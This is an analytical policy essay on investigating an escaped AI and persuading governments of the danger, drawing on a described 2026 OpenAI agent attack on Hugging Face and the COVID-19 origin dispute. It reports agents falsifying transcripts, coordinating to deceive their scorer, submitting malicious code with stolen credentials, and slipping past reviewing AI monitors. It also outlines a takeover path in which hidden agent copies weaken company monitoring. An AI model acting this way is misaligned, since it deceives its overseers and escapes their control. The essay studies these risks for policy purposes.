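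The report is still good evidence. It contains much that OpenAI would presumably have preferred not to publish, including that agents falsified some of their own records, and the investigators got better data by complaining about what they had. But they were working for American organisations at the invitation of an American company, on terms the company had to approve. A Chinese official who wanted to dismiss the findings could easily find reasons to, most of them in METR's own report.

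### When the AI is more capable than its investigators

METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts. There were probably more, because its search missed several cases that it noticed in other ways. According to METR, the agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

METR's main argument that it did not miss serious tampering is that agents which had progressed from crude tests to perfect forgeries should have left some cases in between, and it found none. This argument is reasonable for these agents, which practised clumsily and discussed the results on a message board. It would be much less reassuring about an AI that could succeed on its first attempt and avoided practising where anyone could see.

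Suppose investigators think there is a 50% chance that an AI has seriously altered its records, and then they find nothing wrong. The probability of tampering falls to about 9% if they had a 90% chance of catching it, but only to about 44% if they had a 20% chance. Tampering by a more capable AI would be harder to catch, so a clean result would be weaker evidence, and the investigators might not know how much weaker.

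They would also have to rely on other AI systems. The three investigators could not have read 1,300 transcripts in six days, because many ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of words that a model processes. They gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also the model behind about 5% of the agents they were investigating. The reading agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only some of it. One agent missed a large amount of data for a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

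The reading agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen login details to submit malicious code under a harmless description. The agent that summarised the case did not make clear that this was deceptive, and a second agent, asked to look again, thought the summary might have overstated its seriousness. METR caught no reading agent in an outright lie, but is not confident that it would have noticed one.

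An AI used to read the records may be fooled if it is weaker than the one under investigation. An equally capable AI may be closely related to the suspect and biased in its favor. Investigators could reduce both risks by having models from several developers read the same records separately. They could also plant falsified entries to measure how many each model catches, much as the OPCW tests its laboratories. If an American model and a Chinese model reached the same conclusion, it would be more persuasive to both governments than a finding from either model alone.

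### Candidates for the job

In *Stateless Attribution* (2017), John Davis and colleagues at RAND proposed an international consortium of technical and policy experts from companies, universities and research organisations to investigate major cyberattacks. It would work with the victims' cooperation and publish its findings and methods so that others could check them. The proposal excluded governments to protect the consortium's independence, and nobody has set the consortium up.

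Leaving governments out would be a drawback when investigating an escaped AI, because governments would have to order the shutdowns and are more likely to trust an investigation in which their own experts took part. The experts who know most about advanced AI also tend to work for the companies that build it, so a consortium could easily end up investigating one member with the help of that member's competitors. But publishing the methods would be as useful in investigating an escaped AI as in investigating ordinary hacking.

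The government institutes that test AI models have the skills to check the evidence, and some can examine models before release under agreements with developers. Ten of them, from nine countries and the European Union, formed an international network in November 2024. China was not among the founders and set up its own counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, the following year. The network was built for research and shared testing and has no authority to demand a company's logs. Its members also belong to governments with their own interests, and one of them, Britain's AISI, has had to investigate an incident in its own tests.

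The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a much wider membership. The General Assembly created it in August 2025, with 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. It summarises existing research in an annual report and does not cover military uses of AI. It has no inspectors and no access to companies' records. The United States voted against the appointment of its members in February 2026. The panel might help governments agree on what counts as loss of control, or on how to recognise a genuine log, but a yearly report would be little use in an emergency.

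Together, these bodies have much of what an investigation would need. The institutes have people who can examine a model, and the UN panel has members from countries outside the institutes' network. But none of these bodies has a standing right to see the evidence. The OPCW's experience suggests that governments should grant that right before an incident, and that no single member should be able to withdraw it.

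### The channel between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to create a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. They had already discussed AI at a summit in Beijing in May, when the concern was to stop criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). On 20 September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Chinese officials in New York and proposed an alert system. It would cover incidents that threaten national security (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). The proposal deliberately left out the dispute over American controls on chip exports (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

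Less than a week later, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both announcements, which are almost identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese government calls it AI. That difference matters less than the meaning of "incident", which the White House did not define, as Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Governments that cannot agree on what loss of control means could easily disagree about when to use the channel.

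The U.S.-China alert channel was still unfinished in November. On the 10th, Bessent described it as a direct way to give prompt notice of serious incidents, but offered no start date or procedure for handling alerts, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). A week later, the governments had not said publicly who would staff it, how serious an incident had to be to trigger an alert, or what either side should do after one, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

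Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent praised an understanding that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) doesn't mention the channel. By early December the two governments had agreed to build it, but neither had announced that it was open, and there was no public sign that anyone had used it.

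A working channel could still be valuable. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche compares it with the crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow in the Cold War. He warns that unless the two sides share criteria for giving notice and an idea of how to respond, one could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Even without proving anything, a phone call within the first hour might prevent that mistake.

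But it would be only a call, since nothing the two governments have announced would let Chinese experts examine an American company's logs, or the reverse. When the United States and the Soviet Union opened their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in 1988 to exchange notices about missiles, a new treaty also allowed each to inspect the other's missile sites. An AI agreement that allowed such inspections seems some way off. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, welcomed the dialogue but insisted it must not "drift toward global governance", Stan reports. Bessent, who has led the American side, still speaks of "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers are using. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, another American research organisation, suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, according to EconoTimes. That would at least let each side's experts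 learn the other's methods before they needed to rely on them.

The channel may also fail to cover an escaped AI. As Bessent describes it, each government would report serious incidents involving its own models. If an AI of unknown origin attacked servers in both countries, each government might think it had no duty to report the attack.

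## Agreeing on a danger while its origin is disputed: COVID-19

Early in 2020, governments had to decide whether a new coronavirus from the Chinese city of Wuhan was a serious threat. By mid-March most of them agreed that it was, but they still don't agree on its origin. China controlled much of the early evidence about both the danger and the origin. Other countries soon had patients of their own, and could learn from them how dangerous the virus was, but not how it had first infected people.

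A government warning of an escaped AI could try to follow the same order, arguing about the danger first and about blame later.

### The first reports

In December 2019 doctors in Wuhan noticed patients with an unexplained pneumonia, many of whom had been to the Huanan seafood market. The city's health commission sent urgent notices to hospitals on 30 December, and a Chinese business publication reported on one of them the next morning. The Independent Panel's *COVID-19* (2021), a review requested by the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO), describes three ways WHO learned of the outbreak that day, none of them a formal notification from Beijing. Health officials in Taiwan emailed to ask about the press reports, a disease-monitoring website posted a machine translation of the article, and WHO's office in China noticed a public bulletin about 27 cases.

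Some doctors were reprimanded for trying to warn others. Ai Fen, who ran the emergency department at Wuhan Central Hospital, received a laboratory report on 30 December that mentioned a SARS coronavirus. SARS had killed almost 800 people in 2002 and 2003. Ai shared the report, and Li Wenliang, an eye doctor at the hospital, warned former classmates in a private chat group. The hospital reprimanded Ai, and on 3 January the police made Li sign a statement that he had spread falsehoods. Li caught the virus and died on 7 February. After a public outcry, a national inquiry found that the police had acted improperly, and the police withdrew their reprimand of Li.

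This probably helped hide how dangerous the virus was, because doctors in Wuhan were the first people who could see it spreading between patients and infecting hospital staff. It did not keep the outbreak itself secret, since WHO had heard of it within a day of the notices. Wuhan's officials reported no new cases for much of the first half of January, though China's disease control centre later counted more than 600 people who had fallen ill in the first ten days of the month. On 14 January WHO tweeted that Chinese investigators had found "no clear evidence of human-to-human transmission". Six days later, Chinese experts confirmed on television that the virus was spreading between people. Wuhan went into lockdown on 23 January, after about five million people had left the city, according to its mayor.

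The early warnings at OpenAI in 2026 also didn't reach the people who needed them, but not because anyone was punished for giving them.

China was also slow to release the virus's genome, which other countries needed to build tests. The Wuhan Institute of Virology, a laboratory that studies bat coronaviruses, had sequenced nearly all of it by 2 January. Researchers in Shanghai submitted a complete sequence to GenBank, an open American database, on 5 January, but the sequence became public only on 11 January. Chinese health authorities had told laboratories not to publish findings about the virus without permission, and they closed the Shanghai laboratory for "rectification" the day after the release. An incomplete submission caused part of the delay. A researcher in Beijing had sent GenBank a nearly complete sequence on 28 December, but GenBank did not publish it because the researcher never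 supplied some missing technical details.

After 11 January, other countries depended much less on China. Two days later, WHO published a German laboratory's test protocol and Thailand confirmed the first case outside China. Chinese scientists had isolated the virus by 7 January but did not share live samples. By the end of the month, a laboratory in Melbourne had grown the virus from a local patient's sample and was offering it to researchers elsewhere.

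### The emergency and the lost month

WHO's strongest alarm at the time was a "public health emergency of international concern". Its director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, can declare one after consulting a committee of experts, and the affected country may present its case to that committee. The committee met on 22 and 23 January and split. Several members thought it was too early to declare an emergency, and pointed out that the rules allowed only a full emergency or none. The Independent Panel thinks the outbreak probably met the criteria by 22 January. The committee met again a week later, and Tedros declared the emergency on 30 January, when there were 98 known cases in 18 countries outside China.

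The committee advised that it was "still possible to interrupt virus spread" if countries found and isolated cases, traced contacts and promoted social distancing. Most countries did very little, and many governments took concerted action only in March, after WHO first called the outbreak a pandemic on the 11th. By then, countries had reported 118,000 cases. Unlike the emergency declaration, the word "pandemic" has no legal meaning under the international health rules.

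The Independent Panel calls February 2020 "a lost month". It explains that most governments did not grasp how serious the threat was or know how to respond, and that while they were unsure of the consequences, waiting seemed less burdensome than acting. Several Asian countries that had been through SARS were among those that acted early. They had heard the same WHO announcement as everyone else, but they already thought a new coronavirus was quite likely to be dangerous, and they had plans for one.

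The dispute over the virus's origin had barely begun during the lost month, so it can't explain the delay. Governments had the genome and could read about the hospitals in Wuhan. They accepted that the virus existed, but not that it was dangerous enough to justify the measures needed to stop it. Leaving blame out of an AI emergency would remove one obstacle, but governments might still do nothing.

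### Evidence for a market and for a laboratory

There are two main explanations of how the virus first infected people. It may have jumped from an animal, probably one on sale at the Huanan market, or it may have accidentally escaped from a laboratory.

The early cases are the best evidence that the pandemic began at the market. In 2022 Michael Worobey and colleagues mapped where 155 of the earliest known patients lived, and found that they clustered around the market, including those with no known connection to it. Swabs that contained the virus came disproportionately from the part of the market where traders sold live mammals, and some also contained DNA from raccoon dogs, which can catch such viruses. SARS had earlier reached people through the animal trade. In a second study that year, Jonathan Pekar and colleagues concluded that the virus had probably jumped to humans at least twice,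 which would be unlikely if it had leaked from a laboratory.

Each of these findings has a weakness. Doctors looked first for patients with links to the market, which could have exaggerated the cluster. Only 55 to 66% of the early confirmed cases had such a link, so the market may have been a place where the virus spread quickly after arriving from somewhere else. Pekar and colleagues later corrected an error, and the correction cut their support for two jumps over one from about 60 to 1 to about 4 to 1. Nobody has found an infected animal, but Gounder (2026) points out in *Fact-check* that the market's live mammals were gone before sampling began, so investigators would probably have missed one even if it had been there.

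The case for a laboratory accident starts with the location. The closest known relatives of the virus live in bats in southern China and Laos, more than a thousand kilometres from Wuhan, and Wuhan has one of the world's leading laboratories for studying such viruses. The laboratory did some of this work under fairly weak safety precautions. In 2018 it and its American partners asked a US defence agency to fund a project that included inserting furin cleavage sites, which help a virus enter human cells, into bat coronaviruses. The agency declined. The virus that causes COVID-19 has such a site, which its closest known relatives lack.

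The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) goes further and says this feature "is not found in nature". That is false, as the virologist Joel Wertheim told FactCheck.org, because other coronaviruses have it. A bigger weakness in the case for a lab leak is that nobody has shown that the laboratory had the virus, or one close enough to turn into it. The nearest relative the laboratory has described shares about 96% of the virus's genome, which leaves more than a thousand differences. However, China has not let outsiders examine the laboratory's records.

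Finding an infected animal or a matching virus in a laboratory freezer would be decisive evidence of where the virus came from, but China removed the animals and controls the freezers.

### How the American agencies split

The US government asked its intelligence agencies in 2021 to assess the origin of COVID-19, and has published several assessments since. The agencies favour different explanations, with different levels of confidence.

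| | August 2021 | June 2023 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured an animal origin | Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council, low confidence | The same number, low confidence | The same number, low confidence |
| Favoured a laboratory accident | FBI, moderate confidence | FBI, moderate; Energy Department, low | FBI, moderate; Energy Department and CIA, low |
| Undecided | Three agencies, including the CIA | CIA and one other | One agency |

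In US intelligence assessments, confidence describes how good the evidence is, and "low confidence" usually means that it is fragmentary or hard to corroborate. In January 2025 the CIA assessed with low confidence that a research-related origin was more likely than a natural one, and added that both remained plausible. A headline saying that the CIA blames a laboratory omits the low confidence and the CIA's view that a natural origin was still plausible.

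The CIA's change came from reexamining existing evidence. Fox News quotes Senator Rand Paul, a Republican who has pursued the subject for years, as saying that the outgoing Biden administration ordered the assessment after the 2024 election. The CIA published it days after President Trump returned to office. That timing could give people on either side reason to suspect political motives.

All the agencies agreed that the virus was not a biological weapon, but they disagreed about where it had come from, even though they had access to much the same evidence. Their 2021 summary attributed most of the disagreement to how much weight each agency gave to intelligence reports, scientific papers and the gaps in both. Records that the US government declassified in June 2026 show other reasons.

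Analysts disagreed about how much proof to demand. U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab's conditions were ripe* quotes a March 2020 email in which one analyst wanted "a very high threshold" before concluding that scientists had made the virus more infectious. This analyst thought natural explanations were simpler.

They could also divide up the possibilities differently. Two months later, analysts at Lawrence Livermore, an American national laboratory, gave "equal weight" to a natural origin, the accidental release of a natural virus, and the accidental release of a modified one. If equal weight means equal probability, some kind of laboratory accident has a probability of two-thirds. An analyst who gave equal weight to two possibilities, nature and a laboratory, would make it one-half on the same evidence. Investigators of an AI attack could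 have the same problem if they listed an escaped commercial model, a stolen model and a military model separately, but hostile states as a single possibility.

China's secrecy is even harder to interpret. Suppose one analyst thinks there was a 90% chance that Beijing would refuse to open the laboratory's records if the virus came from there, and an 80% chance if it came from elsewhere, because Beijing would resent the demand either way. If this analyst starts from even odds, the refusal raises their probability of a laboratory origin only to 53%. A second analyst starts from the same odds and agrees on the 90%, but thinks there was only a 30% chance of a refusal if the virus came from elsewhere. The refusal raises this analyst's probability to 75%. Other governments would face the same problem if a government refused to let inspectors into its data centres during an AI emergency.

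In 2023 the Energy Department and the FBI both favoured a laboratory accident as the origin of COVID-19, but for different reasons. Agreement between two agencies can strengthen the case for a conclusion when they reach it independently from separate evidence, but it is much weaker evidence if each rejects the other's argument.

### What WHO asked China for

WHO had tried to settle the question with a joint study. In early 2021 a team of 17 Chinese and 17 international experts met in Wuhan, and in March they judged a laboratory incident "extremely unlikely". WHO's director-general, Tedros, thought the assessment was not "extensive enough", and the United States, Japan, Britain and ten other countries complained that the experts had lacked complete, original data and samples, according to Fortune (2021). Chinese scientists had collected and analysed most of the data before the international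 experts arrived. In July China rejected WHO's plan for a second phase, which would have included audits of Wuhan's laboratories.

WHO then set up a standing group of 27 independent experts. In June 2025, after more than three years, the group reported that most of the available evidence supported an animal origin but that it could not rule out a laboratory accident, according to CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring*. China had not supplied hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, detailed information about the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or information about the work and safety conditions in its laboratories, according to MLO's *WHO takes action to better understand COVID-19* (2025). Health Policy Watch reports that the group also lacked access to key American and German intelligence. Three months before the group's report, German newspapers had revealed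 that Germany's foreign intelligence service privately put the probability of a laboratory accident at 80 to 95% in 2020.

The group's members also disagreed with one another. Global News says one member resigned and three others asked for their names to be removed from the report. According to CGTN's *China's NHC denies part of WHO panel's assessment on COVID-19 origins* (2025), China's National Health Commission objected to part of the report and complained of "manipulation and influence from certain countries". In a later *Nature* article, reproduced by the University of Nebraska Medical Center, 23 of the 27 original members stood by the conclusion that most peer-reviewed evidence points to an animal origin. They added that nobody can be certain when, where or how the virus reached people unless more data appear.

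The group had independent experts from many countries and several years to work, but it could not force anyone to provide what it asked for. The bodies that might investigate an escaped AI also lack this power.

### The demand for blame

Disputes over blame hindered agreement early in the pandemic. In March 2020 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman suggested that the US army might have brought the virus to Wuhan. Later that month the foreign ministers of the G7, a group of large democracies, failed to agree on a joint statement because the United States insisted on calling it the "Wuhan virus", although the other six did not doubt that the virus was dangerous. The UN Security Council did not pass its first resolution on the pandemic until 1 July, largely because the United States and China could not agree on whether to mention WHO.

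In April 2020 Australia called for an independent international inquiry into the origin and spread of the virus. China's ambassador warned that Chinese consumers might stop buying Australian wine and beef. In May China imposed duties of about 80% on Australian barley, and duties on wine followed. China's official reason was that Australia was selling these goods too cheaply, but few Australians believed it.

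In the same month, China supported a resolution at WHO's annual assembly that called for an "impartial, independent and comprehensive" review of the international response. The resolution did not single out China, which responded very differently to a similar request once it was no longer aimed at one country. The resolution led to the Independent Panel, which said its purpose was "not to assign blame" and was able to interview key people in China. But the panel's comparison of national responses names six countries that contained the virus aggressively and none of those with the poorest results. The review also did not settle the origin of the virus.

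China's secrecy began before any foreign government had blamed it for anything. The police had already reprimanded Li Wenliang, and the authorities had already cleared the market. Officials in Wuhan probably feared blame from Beijing more than from Washington, and a promise by other countries to postpone the question of the virus's origin would not have removed that fear.

Six years after the pandemic began, Americans still want someone held responsible for it, and they now mostly accuse one another. In May 2026 James Erdman, a CIA officer who had worked on an official inquiry into the origin, told a Senate committee that CIA analysts had repeatedly favoured a laboratory accident between 2021 and 2023 and that managers had altered or suppressed their findings. According to The Washington Times (2026), Erdman testified that on 12 August 2021 the CIA was considering a public statement in favour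 of a laboratory leak, and that it had dropped the idea five days later. U.S. Right to Know reports that Erdman acknowledged finding no explicit evidence of a coordinated cover-up, and a CIA spokesperson called the testimony "dishonest political theater".

In June the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, released the records containing the Livermore assessment under the title *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*. Anthony Fauci had led the American institute for infectious diseases, which paid for some coronavirus research involving the Wuhan laboratory. In *Tulsi Gabbard's Fauci Files Don't Prove What She Says They Prove*, DiResta (2026) reviewed the 391 pages and found nothing connecting that research to the virus that caused the pandemic. The records did show that officials decided not to use Fauci as a reviewer because people would think he had a conflict of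 interest. DiResta considers both origins plausible.

Fauci appeared before the Senate committee on 29 July and declined to answer dozens of questions, citing his constitutional right not to incriminate himself, according to the Associated Press. The committee voted the following week to hold him in contempt of Congress (Boggs, 2026, *Senate committee votes to hold Dr. Fauci in contempt of Congress*). *Trump officials secretly stall Fauci prosecution over fatal flaw* (Raw Story, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that doubts within the Trump administration had stalled the prosecution by the end of August. Stephen Morrison of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research organisation, told Al Jazeera that the hearing "doesn't advance the debate one inch". The threat of prosecution had given Fauci a strong reason to stay silent, when he might have been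 able to explain a good deal.

But the pressure did bring out some evidence. Congress had passed a law requiring the agencies to review and release more of their intelligence, and the Livermore assessment might otherwise have stayed secret. The committee also obtained diary-like notes that Fauci had kept. According to Truthdig's *The Fauci Hearings*, they describe an early conference call on which only two of 11 virologists defended a natural origin, while the other nine were unsure or suspected a laboratory. In public, Fauci dismissed the laboratory theory in 2020 as "just conspiracy theories". Michigan Public (2026) quotes later notes in which he records becoming almost certain of a natural origin while keeping an open mind. If he had shared his doubts in public, his critics would have had less to expose.

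### Postponing blame for an escaped AI

A government that detected a possible escaped AI could describe what the AI was doing, explain how to look for it, and ask others to check their own networks, without naming a culprit. Agreeing on the danger before the origin worked for COVID-19, though slowly, because other countries could check the danger for themselves and because the first measures, such as isolating patients, were the same whether the virus had come from a market or a laboratory.

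Whether a country could check for an escaped AI itself would depend on where the model was running. If the model had copied itself onto servers in several countries, each country could seize a copy, much as the Melbourne laboratory grew the virus from a local patient. But an AI can also attack a country from servers abroad. The model that attacked Hugging Face was not running on the company's machines, so Hugging Face had no copy to seize.

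Investigators would learn less even from a captured copy of the AI than they did from the virus's genome. Laboratories could use the genome to make tests and start designing vaccines within days. A model's weights don't reveal much about what it will do, and running it to find out could let it escape again. The developer, though, would have earlier versions, training records and staff who knew how the model behaved. No institution had comparable knowledge of the virus unless it came from a laboratory, in which case people might have learned sooner from the laboratory's notes how well it infected humans.

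The closest equivalent to a COVID test might be a list of clues that network operators could search for, such as the storage account and the hostname found at Hugging Face. A government could send such a list to every country without accusing anyone, although that particular hostname would have identified OpenAI.

Some early measures against an AI would also make sense regardless of who was behind it, but RAND's exercise suggested that the larger ones would depend on who that was. A government would therefore have to ask early on whether a rival was directing the AI, whereas it can leave the question of whether a virus came from a market until later.

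The question of where an escaped AI came from has several parts, and only some can wait. Governments need to know at once whether anyone is directing the AI. They also need to identify the model quickly, because its developer can help them study it. They can determine later whether the developer was negligent, who should pay, and which officials ignored warnings.

In practice these are hard to keep apart, because once the developer is named, everyone knows whom to blame. One way to reduce the problem is to give the name privately, and at first only to the governments and companies that need it. The investigation itself could be modeled on air accident investigations. Under international rules, their purpose is to prevent future accidents, not to apportion blame, and any judicial proceedings must be separate. An AI developer might be more willing to give its logs to such investigators than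 to prosecutors.

The developer would still have to believe that the separation would last. A government can promise not to punish a company or a foreign state for what it reveals, but the next government and the courts may not feel bound by that promise. Officials in Beijing have watched American politicians pursue the origin of COVID-19 through three presidential terms. In 2025 a federal judge ordered China to pay the state of Missouri more than $24 billion over its conduct early in the pandemic. If Washington offered to postpone the question of blame during an AI emergency, Beijing would probably expect Washington to return to it.

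Waiting to settle the origin also risks losing evidence. Whoever cleared the Huanan market may only have wanted to stop an outbreak, but they removed the animals that could have settled the argument. Responders to an AI emergency could destroy evidence in the same way by wiping infected servers. If they first copied the servers and gave sealed copies to more than one country, governments could postpone the argument and still have the evidence to settle it. But copying takes time, and an operator who sees an AI spreading will want to switch the machine off immediately.

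A government that knows the AI came from its own country has the simpler option of admitting it. OpenAI's admission in July 2026 settled who had attacked Hugging Face, so investigators could study the agents instead of looking for the culprit. The admission exposed the company to blame, but OpenAI later cooperated even with the Australian inquiry into the Medicare break-in. However, OpenAI wants to keep doing business in Australia, and a government protecting a secret military programme would have much less reason to cooperate.

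## Persuading leaders and the public that the danger is real

When OpenAI admitted in July 2026 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, some people doubted the story. Willison (2026) linked to a post in which Martin Alderson asked whether this was a runaway agent or "a very bad marketing stunt". But Hugging Face backed OpenAI's account. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, found it "mind-blowing that all of this happened autonomously", according to Wilkins (2026), in *Suspicion Grows About OpenAI's Tale About Its Rogue Hacker AI*. By the time METR published its investigation in late August, most of the argument was about what the attack meant.

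Most people agreed that an AI had acted outside human control and knew whose AI it was, but they disagreed about how dangerous it was. Some saw the incident as a badly secured test. Others saw it as a warning shot, meaning an incident with limited harm that people take as evidence of a larger danger to come. A few thought AI systems were already much of the way to a takeover, and others thought the companies were exaggerating for their own benefit. A government that raised the alarm about an escaped AI could face the same disagreement.

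### What July 2026 meant

The argument for calling the OpenAI incident a badly secured test is that OpenAI had asked for most of what the models did. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026), the company had told the models to pursue "advanced exploitation using complex attack paths" and had turned off some of their safeguards, so some critics thought the outcome should not have surprised anyone. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) similarly said that the agents in the Anthropic incidents "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do." Hugging Face was also an unusually easy target because, as Alderson pointed out, it has many interfaces that run untrusted models and code. In *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, Newport doubts that such events show AI systems developing minds of their own, and notes that many systems perform superhuman feats without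 anyone fearing that they will go rogue.

This explains how the agents got out and why nobody stopped them much better than it explains what they did next. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately organised themselves on a message board and falsified their transcripts, though nobody had told them to. One can reject the word "rogue" and still be worried. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes the word as a misleading way of treating software as human, but takes the incidents seriously.

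Nate Soares, who co-wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, called the attack a warning shot within two days of OpenAI's admission. He wanted people to stop making the models smarter, which he thought would probably require global collaboration. Platformer reported that AI safety experts also argued OpenAI's models had reached the "critical" level for hacking ability in the company's safety framework.

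In *Import AI 471*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, was most alarmed by how well the agents cooperated. Some risked failing their own task so that the others could learn something. Clark argues that people are much worse at cooperating and much slower. The governments that would have to respond to an escaped AI could not have organised themselves as quickly as the agents did.

Clark and Soares were already worried about AI, so an optimist's change of mind may be more informative. The economist Joshua Gans had argued against slowing AI down until there was evidence of real harm. After reading METR's report, he concluded in *It's worse* (Gans, 2026) that there now was. Gans is only one person, though, and optimists who read the report without changing their minds had less reason to write about it.

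The most alarming estimate came from Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) wrote that the attack seemed "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier. She was describing how far the behaviour of AI agents had moved towards a takeover, not the probability of one. Six months earlier, the typical publicly known case was a single agent that edited a test or looked up an answer. In July, more than a thousand agents worked together on long projects to deceive their scorer.

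Cotra later added to the post that she thought another jump of the same size in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could lead agents to try to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company. She expected agents to be capable of this within about six months. The group could then weaken the company's monitoring and recruit newer models until it controlled AI development there. It might be able to seize power later, once governments and armies depended on those systems, but she gave no date for that.

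Cotra is worth taking seriously because she had read the transcripts and had expected something much milder, such as a few agents breaking out separately. But "50% of the way" has no unit, and someone who thought the last steps were the hardest would choose a much lower figure from the same facts. The estimate was her personal opinion, and METR's report did not include it.

Cotra said on the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face* that the attack might be "the clearest warning shot we ever get", because later agents might hide their tracks better. If she is right, leaders who wait for a clearer warning may not get one.

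In November, METR reported on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra called the report a "much bigger" update about the risk than the July attack, in a passage quoted in *Crunch time is now more than ever* (Häggström, 2026). The evidence that worries experts most may be hard to use in public, because measurements of research productivity are much less vivid than a break-in.

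### The charge of self-interest

OpenAI and Anthropic may benefit from frightening people. The Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarms, but with motives unclear* (2026) suggests that the companies wanted to achieve political goals before the midterm elections and also had financial motives. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, pointed out in July that OpenAI needed to raise money ahead of a planned stock market listing. According to Thickstun, when investors hear that OpenAI's models are dangerous, they take it to mean that the models are powerful. He recalled that in 2019 OpenAI called its early language model GPT-2 too dangerous to release, and later got a $1 billion investment from Microsoft.

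A New York Post investigation in September went further, according to Hussain (2026), in *Who’s afraid of ‘rogue AI’?*. Citing people in the industry, the newspaper claimed that the two companies had oversold the incidents to win rules that would keep out future competitors. Critics who agree on little else make much the same charge. Bolt (2026) repeats it on a conservative website, in *AI Experts Say That the ‘Rogue AI’ Scare Was Overblown*. Stoller (2026), who opposes monopolies, sees a more immediate danger in letting AI companies decide how they are governed, in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*.

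Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed the warnings on CBS as "doomsday narratives". Huang, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and others argued that companies should develop AI as fast as they could and slow down only if they felt unsafe. But a slowdown would presumably reduce Nvidia's sales of AI chips, so Huang has a financial interest too.

Hussain's main evidence for a publicity campaign is the timing of the disclosures, on 16, 21 and 30 July. The first came from Hugging Face, which did not yet know whose AI had attacked it. The third came from Anthropic, which searched its records because of OpenAI's statement. The timing is weak evidence for either explanation, because a campaign could have produced the same dates, and so could one honest admission that led another company to check its records.

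The admission also hurt OpenAI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in early August, 15 Republican state attorneys general warned the company that it might have broken the law and told it to keep its records. OpenAI delayed the release of a new model, Astra, in the same week. NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports that OpenAI also planned to delay its stock market listing. Delaying the listing is hard to reconcile with a plan to impress investors, although companies put off listings for many reasons.

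Anthropic, which was still preparing to sell shares in November, warned in its filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. This warning deserves more weight than one made in an interview, because a company can face lawsuits and fines for misleading investors in a filing.

An alarm can also be true even if the company raising it would profit from the resulting regulation, for example because it would keep out competitors. The company's motive matters only because it makes the company more likely to raise false alarms.

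### Evidence that could settle the argument

The same incident can be a badly secured test and a warning shot, and a company can profit from it as both, so more than one of these readings can be true. They still lead to different expectations about what investigators would find next.

| Reading | Would become more likely if | Would become less likely if |
|---|---|---|
| A badly secured test | Agents behaved well once the test was sealed and the safeguards were on | Agents organised and falsified records during ordinary work, with the safeguards on |
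| A warning shot | The behaviour appeared in several companies' models and grew with their abilities | More capable models did it less |
| A large part of the way to a takeover | Agents hid from people and tried to keep running after their tasks ended | Agents that could do this easily never tried |
| A self-interested scare | Internal messages showed staff exaggerating the danger or timing the news for effect | Outsiders with full access confirmed the companies' accounts |

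The most useful experiment would be to rerun the test on the same model, properly sealed, first with the safeguards off and then with them on. Only OpenAI can do that, since the outside investigators had no access to the main model. OpenAI also failed to preserve about 10% of the agents' activity logs, according to Fortune (2026). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation in this way.

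The attorneys general may be able to obtain the internal messages, since they have told OpenAI to keep its records. Cotra's forecast from the end of August implies that agents should be able to keep a hidden group running inside an AI company by about the end of February 2027. Researchers could partly check this by testing for that ability in a sealed copy of a company's systems. However, if nobody found a real hidden group, that could mean either that none existed or that one was hiding well.

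### How distrust weakens an alarm

Suppose a company announces that one of its AIs has escaped and is dangerous. Two people hear the news, one who had put the chance of such a danger at 20% and another who had put it at 1%. Both are sure the company would raise the alarm if the danger were real, and they think there is a 5% chance it would do so if there were none. The announcement is therefore 20 times as likely if the danger is real. By Bayes' rule, the first person should now put the chance of danger at about 83% and the second at about 17%.

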